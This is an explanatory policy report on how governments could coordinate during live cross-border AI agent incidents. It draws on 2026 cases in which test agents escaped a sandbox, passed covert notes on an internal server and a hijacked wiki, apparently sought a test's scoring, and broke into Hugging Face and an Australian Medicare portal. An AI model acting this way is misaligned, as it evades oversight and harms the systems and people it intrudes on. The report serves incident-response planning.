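# Coordinating national authorities during a live cross-border AI incident

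## What is a live cross-border AI incident, and what must governments decide in the first hours?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it carry out a series of actions on computers by itself. Companies use agents to write software, test security and do office work, sometimes running hundreds at once. Agents can do damage, either because someone directs them to or because they go beyond their assigned task. Because agents work over the internet, the company that built them, the machines they run on and the people they harm may all be in different countries.

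Governments have decades-old arrangements for cross-border epidemics, bank failures and computer attacks. For AI agents, they have some reporting laws, a few technical institutes and many agencies whose existing powers might apply. It is unclear who would lead the response while an incident was still spreading, who would inform whom, and who could have the agents stopped.

### Incidents, live incidents and containment

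"AI incident" has no settled definition. The Future Society (2026), an AI governance nonprofit, listed unclear and inconsistent definitions first among its findings from the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a recurring conference. Legislators who have defined the term have mostly tied it to harm that has already happened. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, compared the "serious incident" of the EU's AI Act with the "critical safety incident" of SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models. They read SB 53 as covering the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone with a copy to run it) only if death, injury or property damage follows. The only trigger they found that requires no confirmed harm is a clause in SB 53 on models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls.

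Such definitions are adequate for a regulator compiling a record, but someone trying to stop an incident under way needs a wider one that covers any event in which an AI system causes harm or is clearly on course to cause it. The incident is live while it is in progress and authorities can still affect how far it spreads.

In an emergency, an AI incident counts as cross-border when one country cannot stop it alone. Gomez and colleagues make this one of eight criteria for escalating an incident from national handling to international coordination. A chatbot that gives bad advice in forty countries may do great harm and still not need joint containment if its maker can correct it from one office.

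Containment means stopping the spread, for example by halting a model, revoking credentials, shutting down servers or blocking traffic. It does not by itself end the incident. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which covers catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containment from "threat neutralization", the removal of the cause. Lifting containment before removing the cause lets the spread resume. This also applies to smaller incidents, such as when a hospital reconnects its network while the agents still have working passwords.

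Attribution means establishing which system, company or state caused the incident. The question of whether a state was behind it can probably wait until the emergency is over, but the system must be identified during the emergency, because nobody can halt a model without knowing whose it is. Some other defensive steps don't require attribution. For example, a hospital can block an internet address without knowing who is using it.

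### Leading, sharing information and ordering containment

Responding to a live incident involves three tasks: leading, sharing information and ordering containment. A body can be well placed for one task but useless for another. The lead authority sets priorities and settles disagreements among the authorities involved. Sharing information means passing what one party knows to another that can use it. Ordering containment means compelling someone to switch something off.

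Legislators have so far concentrated on notification, a narrow part of the second task. Notification is a formal report of an incident to an authority, usually with a legal deadline that may run to days. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, describes reporting as going one way, from industry to government, after the event, while response happens in real time and in several directions. The slides caution against treating a duty to report as a substitute for being able to respond. The Future Society's *AI security policy* also distinguishes reporting from response.

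Companies have the best information. The developer of the model holds the logs of what the agents did, and the cloud provider, which rents out the servers, knows which customer is paying for them. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* observes that the developer will have the fastest access to technical evidence in the first hours, but also a lot at stake in how the incident is described. Among public bodies, the victim usually first calls a computer emergency response team (CERT), a technical team that handles computer security incidents for a country or organisation and has counterparts abroad. Intelligence agencies may know more than a CERT but be able to share less of it. The two can overlap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which deals with cyber incidents, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers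 much more than defenders*.

AI safety or security institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. They understand the systems better than anyone else in government but usually cannot give orders. The UK's AI Security Institute calls itself a research organisation in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends giving these institutes formal crisis roles in advance.

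Companies can also contain an incident fastest. Their terms of service let a developer cut off an account, or a cloud provider suspend a customer's servers, without waiting for a government. Public authorities act more slowly, and their powers are divided among several bodies. Police can seize a server, generally with a court's permission. A sector supervisor, such as a health ministry or a banking regulator, can direct the hospitals or banks it oversees. An AI regulator may be able to restrict a model if its statute allows it, while CERTs mostly advise.

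When these bodies disagree inside one country (the health ministry wants its systems back, the police want them left untouched as evidence), the head of government can decide. No one has that authority between countries. Mengesha points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that no single actor has authority across regulators, infrastructure operators, laboratories and cloud providers, and expects that some of the critical conversations between them would happen for the first time during a crisis. National authorities have already acted separately in a milder incident, when the image generator of the chatbot Grok produced non-consensual sexual images at a peak rate that Gomez and colleagues put at about 6,700 an hour. Just Security judged the global response a failure, even though hardly anyone disputed that something was wrong.

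International law bars a state from enforcing its orders on another state's territory without that state's consent, so police in one country cannot enter a data centre in another on their own authority. They can ask for help informally or through the courts. The informal route is faster, but only the court route is binding. Gruetzemacher concludes that stopping an AI system entrenched in several countries will require governments either to coordinate or to violate other states' sovereignty.

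There is a large exception in practice, though, because an order to a company can take effect in other countries. The home authority, in the country where a developer is based, can order it to halt a model, and the model then stops everywhere the developer controls it. Host authorities, in the other countries where the company operates or does harm, have leverage over it only to the extent that it has staff, property or customers there that it doesn't want to lose.

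### Four countries, one incident

In a hypothetical case, a company in country A has built a model and sells agents based on it. Some of these agents run on rented servers in countries B and C. From there they get into the networks of several hospitals in country D, where patient records and appointment systems begin to fail. None of the four governments intended this, and at the start nobody in D knows that AI is involved. The first hours are counted from when the first hospital system goes down.

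| Country | Hour 1 | Hour 6 | Hour 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** (developer) | The government sees nothing. The company may have odd activity in its logs, but no reason yet to look. | The company hears from the cloud provider in B and finds the accounts. It can cut them off. The government knows what the company chooses to tell it. | The government has a request from D. It can press the company to halt the model, or order a halt if the law provides that power. |
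| **B** (servers) | The government sees nothing. The cloud provider sees a paying customer. | The CERT has a message from D and passes it to the provider, which can suspend the servers. | The servers are off. Police can seek a court order to keep the data, which both A and D want. |
| **C** (servers) | As in B. | It is night, and D's message sits in an inbox. The agents keep running. | The provider wants a court order before it cuts off a customer. The government can seek one. |
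| **D** (hospitals) | The government sees failing hospitals and suspects ordinary criminals or a software fault. It can disconnect networks and divert ambulances. | The CERT has traced traffic to B and C. It can block that traffic and ask for help. | The government learns from B that agents were responsible. It can keep hospitals offline and warn the public, but can compel nobody in A, B or C. |

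C is delayed because it has no focal point for such cases. A focal point is an office that a country names in advance to send and receive urgent messages at any hour.

How much A can do depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the company's own machines in A, and the programs on the rented servers consult it over the internet, the company can stop the agents in both B and C by refusing their requests. If the rented servers hold copies of the model weights, refusing requests has no effect, and B and C must each shut down the servers on their own territory. D cannot tell from the evidence at its hospitals which case applies.

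The evidence is also split, with the cause visible, if anywhere, in A and the harm visible in D. Gomez and colleagues argue for raising an international alarm before anyone has confirmed harm when three conditions hold together: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single actor can see both the route to the harm and the harm itself. The four-country case meets the third condition from the start and comes close to meeting the others as soon as patients are at risk. But someone must have enough information to raise the alarm, and in the table nobody does at hour 1. According to *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a trigger is workable only if it is clear who holds which data at each point.

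### Why hours matter

The best recent evidence of how much worse an incident could get between hour 1 and hour 24 comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the UK AI Security Institute published on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for testing what attackers can do. It imitates the systems of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike in earlier ranges, the institute did not plant a weak route into it. A security firm helped build the range and the NCSC reviewed its design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

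OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised this network without human help in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra; the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Progress had been quick. In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a much easier range, which the institute thought would take human experts 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

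On the timeline of the four-country case, agents as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could take over another network before hour 6 if they matched its best run, or before hour 24 if they matched a typical one. They could also attack several networks at once. A hundred attempts at the median price would cost roughly $17,000, which is not much of an obstacle.

Some of the test's limits bear directly on what a government could achieve. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the versions that the public uses. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the other limits. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login credentials. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no real users. Most importantly, it had automated defences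 but no security team monitoring and responding, so the test cannot show whether the agents would have escaped notice or kept their access once somebody tried to remove them. The institute regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities. The figures seem a fair warning for a hospital with nobody monitoring its network overnight, but they provide little evidence about one with an alert security team.

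Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that AI speeds up attacks, though less strongly. Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the NCSC has seen this rise since September, with attackers gaining speed and scale but still exploiting old weaknesses. According to Simon (2026) in *The Crowd in the Machine*, the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face involved about seven hundred agents and lasted several days. A live incident may therefore leave more time than the cyber range suggests, but it would be unwise to plan on it.

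### The decisions that cannot wait

D faces the earliest decision. With almost no information, it must choose whether to disconnect hospitals that still work in order to protect them. Disconnecting too many is certain to harm patients immediately, but waiting for a diagnosis, which depends on records in other countries, risks greater harm later.

D must also decide when to call for help abroad, and on how much evidence. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should set off an emergency response. An early alarm may turn out to concern an ordinary software fault, and a few false alarms would make the next one easier to ignore. Still, a late warning would do more harm here than a mistaken one. A mistaken message to B and C at hour 2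 would waste some officials' evening, while waiting until hour 6 to send a correct one would give the agents four more hours.

B has to choose between stopping the agents and learning about them. Shutting down a server may wipe the working memory that shows what the agents were doing and where else they had gone. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* advises investigators to secure logs and record model versions at the start, and to pause access to the model where they can. With hospitals failing, B may not be able to do both fully.

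A and its company must decide how much to halt. Cutting off the accounts that B has identified causes little disruption, but misses any agents working under other names. Halting the whole model stops those too, as long as it runs on the company's machines, but every other customer loses the service, perhaps including hospitals elsewhere. The right choice depends partly on the kind of incident. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, which end once someone breaks the connection that sustains them, from adversarial cases, in which an AI system works against the response and adapts to it. For accidents he recommends automatic circuit-breakers prepared in advance, and for adversarial cases a planned series of stronger measures that officials authorise step by step. At hour 6, A may well not know which kind of incident it is facing.

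Finally, the four governments must decide who leads. D has the strongest claim to set priorities, since its patients are in danger, but the company is in A and the servers are in B and C. Negotiating this during the incident may take too long. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, have observed similar negotiations in table-top exercises, where participants act out a crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that international negotiations were too slow during the crisis, and that governments had to rely on whatever information the developer chose to share.

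## How did governments learn of the 2026 agent break-ins, and what did they do?

In the summer of 2026, governments depended on developers for information in real incidents as well as in exercises. Agents run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, got into an Australian government website in June and into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face told police about the July break-in at least four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI told Australia about the June break-in twelve weeks late, in an email to a mailbox meant for tips from the public.

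Neither break-in did grave harm, and in both cases the agents had finished with the victim's systems before any authority could have stopped them. The cases are therefore good evidence of how long a warning takes to reach governments, though weaker as a guide to how governments would respond to an incident that was still spreading.

### Twenty-eight days at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents in a sandbox (a test environment with no open internet connection), with some safeguards switched off. The agents found a way out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke in to look for it.

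Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the source for the fact that the police were notified.

| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents' activity on its internal network. The test continues. | – |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal server offline. | 8 |
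| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber testing. | 2 |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet. | 1 |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face. | 3 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in and says it has told law enforcement. | 3 (from 13 July) |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link to its own agents and informs Hugging Face. | 4 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. | 1 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. | 4 |

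OpenAI took 28 days to get from the June alert to halting the model, and the compromise of Hugging Face began exactly halfway through.

In May, before the alert, agents in training began leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent doing this and also saw agents accessing the internet against the rules. The alert on Saturday, 27 June, concerned agents probing OpenAI's internal network. Responders correctly traced the activity to a cyber test whose agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop.

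A week later the agents' traffic brought the server down, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, closed the routes they knew about, and let testing resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. The agents set up a new message board the next day.

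Once the agents could run their own commands at Hugging Face, they gained administrator access to several parts of its computing infrastructure in less than 13 hours. That falls within the first day of the four-country example's timeline. The 11th of July was a Saturday. Hugging Face said afterwards that it had changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

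Hugging Face's own team detected and stopped the intrusion, but then had trouble analysing the agents' roughly 17,600 actions, most of which had failed. The team first turned to Anthropic's models, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The models refused much of the work because of their safety rules, so the team switched to an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

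OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. It found its connection to the incident three days later, after a 19 July alert about agents inside its own infrastructure. The alert at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face, but staff following it up found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

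Each company held part of the answer. It is unclear when Hugging Face came across the server name. If it already had the name on 17 July, a fuller conversation that day could have saved three days.

Those days mattered because the source of the incident was still running. In Gruetzemacher's terms, Hugging Face had contained the incident on its own systems, but nobody had neutralised the threat. On 19 July, six days after the activity at Hugging Face ended, agents at OpenAI took administrator control of more of the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI stopped the test soon afterwards and by 23 July believed it had shut down all work involving the research model and its close relatives, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. An official who relied only on Hugging Face's 16 July post would not have known about these later events.

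### What American and European authorities heard

The FBI was probably the first public authority to know. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had reported the break-in to unnamed law enforcement agencies. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, Reuters' sources said that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack. The exact day Hugging Face contacted the FBI is not public, and the FBI declined to comment for Forlini's article. The link to OpenAI came from two companies comparing stolen credentials, not from the FBI.

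The White House's involvement became public on 23 July, a week after Hugging Face's disclosure. An official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington the following week to press for the quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

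Other American bodies then began investigating. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Altman on 31 July asking for a briefing. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The state's AI law, SB 53, did not cover the break-in, according to Pho (2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), but California still sued on 16 November, calling the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI*). These actions assign responsibility after the fact and could not have shortened the 28 days.

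The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, seems to have heard from OpenAI directly. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) also write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office.

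Nobody has published the date of that message. OpenAI found the link on 20 July and announced it on 21 July. If the official's remark was accurate and referred to this incident, the AI Office heard within about a day of OpenAI finding the link. That is faster than most reporting laws require, but the agents had left Hugging Face's systems a week earlier.

The AI Office could have compelled OpenAI to do little in July, because its powers to demand documents, examine models and impose fines only took effect on 2 August. The Next Web reported that the unit that would use those powers had 36 people. By mid-October the office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests became public twelve weeks after OpenAI had admitted its role. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which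 summarises reporting by Euronews, adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies.

Some other governments could rely only on published accounts. On 21 July, Thailand's national CERT, ThaiCERT, relayed what Hugging Face had disclosed five days earlier in a notice titled *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). A public post can reach every CERT at once and requires no treaty, but it depends on the victim noticing the attack and being willing to admit it.

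### OpenAI's account, its critics and METR

OpenAI describes the break-in as an unintended by-product of agents trying to pass a test. It says that the test conditions were unlike those of its commercial products, and that the monitoring it uses on those products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. It also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and it has promised to centralise how it handles incidents.

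In its first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true only in a narrow sense, because by the company's later account the discovery came from the 19 July alert, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack, and the alert concerned different actions by the agents.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed there had been no malicious intent, but he criticised OpenAI's monitoring. He said in Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) that a company can analyse its agents' logs, and called this the "101 of agent monitoring". The House Democrats similarly complained that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and disrupt the activity as it happened. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* relays an explanation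 in OpenAI's defence, that the company tests several advanced models at once and the volume of records makes a single rogue agent hard to pick out.

That explanation is plausible for 11 July but does not fit 27 June, when the monitoring tool raised an alert and staff found the agents, identified the test and saw the message board. They decided that what they had found wasn't serious enough to stop the run. This kind of failure is probably more worrying for governments, because any duty to notify begins with somebody inside the company recognising that there is an incident to report.

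Rewards in training may have encouraged the agents' behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found that, in one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken. In some cases the training process had rewarded them for it.

The main outside check on OpenAI's account is an analysis by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board, many more than the 700 or so that joined the attack. OpenAI had thought the agents were isolated. METR also partly disagreed with OpenAI's first account of the motive, given in July, that the models were trying to get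 the test's solutions. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. This difference matters to responders because agents trying to learn about scoring may next target the systems of whoever does the scoring.

METR's investigation is less useful for establishing who knew what. OpenAI requested it and asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates exclude the decision to let the test run in June and everything OpenAI did after discovering the link. The public still relies mostly on OpenAI's own report and Reuters' unnamed sources for information about these events, though the two accounts broadly agree on their order.

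### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is closer to the four-country example because the developer and the affected system were in different countries. In June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for health spending figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

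In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Most of the dates below come from the chronology that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds from them. The dates of the technical briefing and the announcement come from Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The break-in happened early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The prime minister and most news reports use 18 June.

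| Date in Australia | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal. | – |
| 12 August (at the latest) | OpenAI's security team documents the break-in internally. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team sees the email. | 1 |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal has a security flaw. | 4 |
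| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber and AI bodies have heard. | 4 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing. | 3 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public. | 2 |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of these 97 days. For about the first 54, it did not know about the break-in, which it later found by reviewing billions of past agent runs. The next 29 are harder to excuse, because OpenAI had written up the incident but had not told the owner of the government server that its agent had got in. During that time, anyone else who found the flaw could presumably still have used it. Albanese told reporters that the company had taken "way too long", and he also objected to how it had given notice.

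The emails show that the Australian government also lost time. OpenAI's message arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, in an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. A team checks that inbox once a day, and nobody noticed the message until 2.12 on Friday afternoon, about 35 and a half hours later. The following Monday, the team began to check whether the reported flaw was real, and the agency's chief information security officer gave other technology executives a first warning about "a potential vulnerability".

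OpenAI's wording may have slowed the response further. The company presented its message as a report of a security vulnerability. Agencies receive many such reports from well-meaning outsiders, and the sensible first step is to check that the flaw exists. But the message also said that an OpenAI model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, had read parts of its internal files, and had created a test file on it. Anyone classifying the message by its content would have called it an intrusion by a foreign company's AI agent, and might have referred it to the national level the same day. Instead, nine days passed before word had reached the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

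It would be unfair to judge those nine days as a response to an emergency. OpenAI had written that it found no evidence of access to patient records or of continuing access, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, later called the data "not particularly sensitive". Staff might well have moved faster on worse news, but they would have had to open the email first to know it was urgent, and in the four-country example the first 35 hours would have covered the whole table.

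Even after the warning had reached the top of government, officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September, according to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services. OpenAI held the logs. It also had some control over when the breach became public, and the released messages show government staff worrying that the company would announce it before they were ready.

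The Australian government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. It also set up a task force and a rapid review by its agencies, and announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had not detected the intrusion themselves. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were potentially affected. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026).

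### Other cases that came out in 2026

The AI Office's requests for information also concern a recent Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anthropic, like OpenAI, had told the Commission before the matter became public.

In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September, although Reuters found that its leadership had known for weeks. The company later filed an incident report with the European Commission, which confirmed receiving it but would not say when OpenAI had sent it.

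In another case, which the Commission calls "RubyGems", the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Whether the law required one is a separate question. If the contact came early and was detailed enough to act on, it was more useful to officials following events than a formal report would have been.

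### Who led, who shared information and who ordered containment

No public authority appears to have led the response to the Hugging Face break-in, and each company ran its own. OpenAI's teams reported to its executives and worked with outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI mentions no instruction from any government in its description of this response.

The two companies did several jobs that would normally fall at least partly to public bodies. They established whose agents were responsible. OpenAI promised to tell the owners of other services its agents had used, including four where the agents had got into accounts during the attack. It preserved evidence about its own conduct, chose the outside investigators and set the dates they would examine. It also decided, step by step, how much to shut down. After the attack, OpenAI gave the victim, Hugging Face, access to its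 models with fewer restrictions so that the team could use them for defence.

An authority might have done better at identifying the source of the attack. With Hugging Face's report, an agency could have directly asked the few developers whose models were capable of such an attack to search their logs. Hugging Face's public post had a similar effect, but it left OpenAI to work out what to look for, and OpenAI began by asking about its own data. It is harder to see how an authority could have improved containment once the link was known. Only OpenAI could find every running copy of the research model, and even OpenAI missed one for several days. An order to stop would have been better timed on 27 June or 5 July, but no government had any reason then to think that something was wrong.

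Services Australia was the first to handle the Medicare case, and it treated the matter as a fault in its own software. The government owned the portal, so it could close it without anyone's permission. Closing it protected the data from later intruders, but the agent had taken the data it was after long before. A host authority facing agents that were still active would have needed someone at OpenAI to stop them. The contacts on record were OpenAI's message to Services Australia's public mailbox and Albanese's telephone call to Altman two weeks later, while both were in New York for the UN General Assembly. Neither went through the United States government, OpenAI's home authority.

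## How do computer emergency response teams work together, and what have they stopped?

OpenAI's warning to Australia sat unread in a public mailbox for a day and a half. Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) have worked on that kind of problem since 1988 and have handled several fast-moving cross-border incidents. In the best-known cases, though, a private company or a single researcher took the decisive step, and the official teams played a supporting role.

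### From the Morris worm to a worldwide forum

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, onto the early internet. He seems not to have intended damage, but a design error made the worm reinfect the same machines until they slowed to a halt. The usual rough estimate is that it infected 6,000 of the about 60,000 computers then connected.

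Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and had fixes within about a day. Distributing the fixes was harder, because the experts normally reached one another over the network the worm was spreading through, and many sites had disconnected from it to protect themselves. A friend of Morris posted an anonymous warning explaining how to stop the worm, but it arrived too late to help much.

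Later that month the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for a coordination team at Carnegie Mellon University, the first CERT. The university still owns the name as a trademark, and many later teams call themselves computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) instead. In 1990 the existing teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) so that they would know whom to call. According to SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026), its membership has passed 820 teams in more than 110 countries and includes government bodies and companies such as Google and Airbus.

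Countries do not agree on exactly what a national CERT is. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the typical one as a team that a government has formally designated to coordinate the national response and deal with foreign counterparts. Some teams serve the whole country, while others serve only the government or certain industries. There is no worldwide network for national teams alone, so they cooperate through bodies that also admit other kinds of teams, such as FIRST, and through regional groups and bilateral agreements.

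A 2016 EU directive created the CSIRTs Network, in which the member states' teams exchange information about incidents. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the network. A separate body, EU-CyCLONe, brings together the officials who manage large crises.

### How a warning travels

A team that shares details of an attack risks embarrassing the victim or alerting the attacker. To limit this risk, teams mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains. The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the message more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender.

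| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force, but a team that ignores them can expect to receive less information in future. The labels can also slow a response. In the four-country example, D's CERT asks B's CERT for help with attacks coming from rented servers. If D marks the message AMBER, B's team can forward it to the cloud provider, as long as the provider is one of the organisations the team serves. If a cautious official in D chooses AMBER+STRICT, B's team must first ask D for permission, and may have to wait if D is busy.

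Most of the system depends on people who already know each other. Dominioni and Hinkel gathered evidence from twelve national teams, including those of Russia, Japan and Brazil, and found that lack of trust was the most pervasive obstacle, and was worse between countries than within them. Trust is also lost when the staff who built it leave, so high turnover in one team weakens its links abroad. Some teams share information only in exchange for something, or answer a request only once the incident is spreading to their own country. Under that rule, C might delay answering D's message because its own networks are unharmed, even if someone were awake to read it.

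### Conficker, 2008 to 2009

Conficker was a worm that infected millions of Windows computers. Each day, every infected computer generated the same new list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could run the same calculation, register any one of those addresses and leave instructions there. To prevent this, defenders had to control every address on the list, every day. They could not use the addresses to send their own instructions because the worm accepted only code carrying the author's cryptographic signature.

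Most of what follows comes from two reviews. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members of the volunteer group that fought the Conficker worm. Piscitello wrote *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) as a security specialist at ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. Both reviews therefore rely heavily on participants judging their own work, although both describe the failures frankly.

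| Date | Step | Days since detection |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2008 | Researchers detect Conficker. Its lists use five top-level domains, such as .com and .org. | 0 |
| 29 December | A second version also spreads through USB sticks and uses eight top-level domains. | 38 |
| 28 January 2009 | Researchers set up a shared mailing list, and one of them asks ICANN for help. | 68 |
| 3 February | Researchers, registries, ICANN and the FBI meet in Atlanta. | 74 |
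| 12 February | The group announces itself, having registered every address for the next ten days. | 83 |
| 4 March | Researchers establish that a new version will generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April. | 103 |
| Mid-March | Members of US-CERT, the American government's team, join the mailing list. | about 115 |
| 1 April | The larger lists take effect, and no attack follows. | 131 |
| 7 April | The author distributes another version without using the addresses. | 137 |

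Sensors at SRI International, a research institute, recorded about 3,000 computers an hour infected with the worm trying to get in during most of 20 November, and 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning. For the next two months, individual researchers registered addresses by hand. One small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 a day, at first at its own expense. An earlier attempt to hold addresses this way, against the spam network Srizbi, failed after about two weeks because the company registering them could no longer afford it.

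Progress was quick once the registries, which run top-level domains, joined. Three companies controlled the five top-level domains that the first version used. ICANN waived its fees, which nobody had asked it to do before. China's registry, which has close ties to the government, agreed to block the .cn addresses soon after a public holiday ended, though the volunteers had expected this to be difficult. But China kept the resulting data on infected computers to itself, and attempts to exchange such data with the United States caused friction.

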